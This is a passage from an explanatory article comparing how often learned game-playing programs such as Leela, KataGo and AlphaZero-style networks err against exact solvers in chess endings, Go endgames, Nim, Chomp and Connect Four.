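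These rates aren't directly comparable with Haque's, because her strong network had a rating of 3,062 and the new tests also included positions in which no move could be a mistake. Which program did better depended on the ending. In won positions with a rook against a bare king, Stockfish made no mistakes and Leela made 23. In drawn positions with a bishop and knight against a pawn, Stockfish made mistakes 7.5% of the time and Leela 3.6%.

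Some of the mistakes came in positions that people find easy. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes in won positions occurred when White was attacking the pawn. A human player would usually capture the pawn and leave Black with a bare king. Sadmine and colleagues then tested both programs on four sets of four-piece endgames, letting them search 400 positions per move, and both made far fewer mistakes.

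### Go endings with exact solutions

Researchers can't build endgame tables for Go as they do for chess, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But late in a game, safe stones can divide the board into regions that don't affect one another. An exact solver can analyse each region separately and combine the results. If there are ten regions with 100 possible positions each, it analyses 1,000 local positions instead of 100^10 combinations.

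Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo. They started with 22 problems from a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% when it searched 100 positions. The solver then played out perfect games from versions of nine of the problems, which gave 126 further positions. KataGo chose a winning move in 94% of these without search and in 98% with it.

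The second set was easier partly because many of its positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many moves are correct, since a player who chooses at random will be right half the time if half of the legal moves win.

The solver and KataGo also played each other from 120 positions that White can win. As White, the solver won all 120 games and KataGo won 109. KataGo searched 100 positions per move according to the talk by Haque and colleagues, and 500 according to Husna and Müller. This result is consistent with a 98% success rate on single moves, because one mistake is enough to lose. A player who makes a mistake on 1.7% of moves will lose about 9% of games that require five or six correct moves.

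In one of the original problems, KataGo never found the only winning move, even after searching 200,000 positions. Its network gave that move a probability of 10% and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. The search switched between the three losing moves and estimated White's chance of winning at 30 to 34%, although White has a forced win.

More search sometimes made KataGo worse. As Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 positions, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 positions but later switched to a losing one. Its estimates for both moves were high, so they were not a reliable way to distinguish the two.

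Half a point is a tiny margin in Go. An estimate of the final score that is off by one point would be very good in most games but useless in these problems. Unlike the ring attack on KataGo, the problems weren't designed to exploit a program.

### Why Nim is hard to learn from self-play

Nim has a short rule for perfect play, so a network could in principle learn it and play perfectly on boards of any size. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and found that it could handle fewer than 10 piles, where they would have expected 50 or more. On larger boards, its moves and its estimates of who was winning were no better than guessing.

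Bouton's rule depends on parity, which means whether a number is odd or even. A player who sees 99 of 100 random binary digits can only guess whether the number of ones is odd, because the hidden digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In chess, seeing most of the board usually helps. For example, if White has an extra queen in the visible part, White is probably winning.

This matters because a network learns by making many small changes, each of which should improve its predictions a little. A rule that uses only some of the digits is a natural step toward one that uses all of them, but for random digits it predicts parity no better than a coin toss, so training does not favour it. Researchers have built networks by hand that compute parity perfectly, so the difficulty is in learning the rule.

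Self-play adds a second difficulty. The program labels each position with the result of the game, but when both sides play badly, the wrong side often wins. Zhou and Riis cite earlier experiments in which a network predicting parity did no better than guessing when a modest share of its training labels were wrong. The program then keeps playing badly, so its labels don't improve.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. These correspond roughly to weak and strong solutions, but without a proof. Zhou and Riis illustrate the difference with a Nim board that has one pile of two matches and many piles of one.

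Suppose there are 100 piles of one match and one pile of two. The first player wins by taking both matches from the larger pile. Each later move removes one match, so the first player is sure to take the last one. A program can become a champion on this board by memorizing that first move. But if some of the single matches are gone and the pile of two remains, the right move depends on how many single matches are left. The player has to take both matches from the pile of two if that number is even, and only one if it is odd. An expert therefore needs to know whether the number of single-match piles, which can be as high as 100, is even or odd.

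Zhou and Riis also tried Leela on a chess position built to behave like a small game of Nim. Its network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50% and the winning one 21%. Here, searching just a few positions corrected the mistake.

### Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Chomp and on Connect Four, which has an exact solver for the whole game. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it together with every square below it, to its right, or both. The player who takes the top-left square loses.

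On square boards, the first player can win Chomp by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left one, which leaves only the top row and the left column. These have the same length, so the first player can then answer every move in one with the same move in the other. The program played this way in the two games that Kong and colleagues list for square boards. On boards of 9 × 10 and 10 × 11, where that opening would leave a row and column of different lengths, it made mistakes from the first move.

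The researchers then used some of the solver's answers in training, so the network learned to predict the best moves as well as learning from self-play. The table compares this training with self-play alone. Each program played 60 games against itself and chose moves in a small sample of random positions.

| Game | Training | Moves that matched the solver | Perfect games | Correct in random positions |
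|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver's answers | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play only | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's answers | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play only | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's answers | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

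On the 10 × 11 board, the program trained with the solver's answers played all 60 games perfectly but chose a wrong move in 6 of the 35 random positions. In Zhou and Riis's terms, it may be a champion but isn't an expert. The games don't prove that it is a champion, because it played only against itself and a different opponent could make moves that never came up. On the 9 × 10 board, it chose correctly in all 34 random positions but made mistakes in 26 of its games. A program that goes wrong on 5.2% of moves has about a 16% chance of getting 34 in a row right, so a perfect score on that small sample isn't surprising.

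The Connect Four figures exaggerate the number of serious mistakes. The solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move can count as wrong without changing the result. Kong and colleagues list one complete game by the program trained only on self-play. By the solver's ranking, 8 of the 39 moves were wrong, but 3 of these only delayed a win or hastened a loss.

The other five changed the outcome that would follow from perfect play. The first player opened in the sixth column, which turned a win into a loss. The second player later reduced its win to a draw, the first player made an error that restored that win, and the second player then made two more errors that turned the win into a draw and the draw into a loss. The first player won, as it would have with perfect play from the start, so the final score did not reveal these mistakes.

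In this program's Connect Four games, the solver evaluated 814 positions as lost for the player to move, but that player went on to win from 117 of them. Self-play training would wrongly label all 117 as wins. Zhou and Riis describe the same kind of wrong label in Nim.

The experiment doesn't show how well AlphaZero's method could play Connect Four with more training. The program trained on 14,000 games, in 20 rounds of 700. At about 36 moves per game, that is roughly 500,000 positions, or one in nine million of the game's positions. AlphaZero's training for chess used about 2.9 billion positions. Kong and colleagues ran each training setup three times and tested only the final networks. They note that different search budgets or network designs might change the results.

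### From solved fragments to whole games

A strong solution of chess plays perfectly from every legal position, including endings with few pieces. Leela made 89 mistakes in such endings with 1,600 simulations, so it is not a strong solution. It could still be a weak solution, which only has to play perfectly from the start of the game, because it might never reach those positions. In Connect Four, the losing first move rules out both kinds of solution.

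It is much harder to estimate from these error rates how often a program goes wrong in the rest of the game. In Haque's study, the strong network's error rates without search rise about eightfold from four pieces to five. In the study by Sadmine and colleagues, Leela's overall rate without search about doubles, from 0.9% to 1.7%. The two studies used different endings and networks, and we cannot extrapolate either trend to positions with 20 or 30 pieces. Newer networks may also make fewer mistakes.

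These chess studies also give every position in an ending the same weight, however unlikely it is to occur in a game. A random position may be unlike any the network saw in training, which could make the program seem worse than it is. But random positions also often contain an easy capture, which strong players rarely leave, and this could make the program seem better than it is. Researchers could reduce this problem by taking endings from actual games and looking them up in the same tables.

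Learned players make serious mistakes in ordinary play. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Stockfish and Leela in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela failed to find the checkmate even after examining more than a million positions. They expect a traditional chess program would typically find it almost at once.

Many of the measured mistakes would disappear with as much search as programs use in real games. But a program choosing a move in the middle of a game may visit an ending deep in its search only once or twice. It then relies on the network's estimate, and an estimate of 0.91 for a drawn ending could lead it to trade pieces and give up a winning position. Leela can avoid this by using endgame tablebases during its search, but only in endings the tablebases cover.
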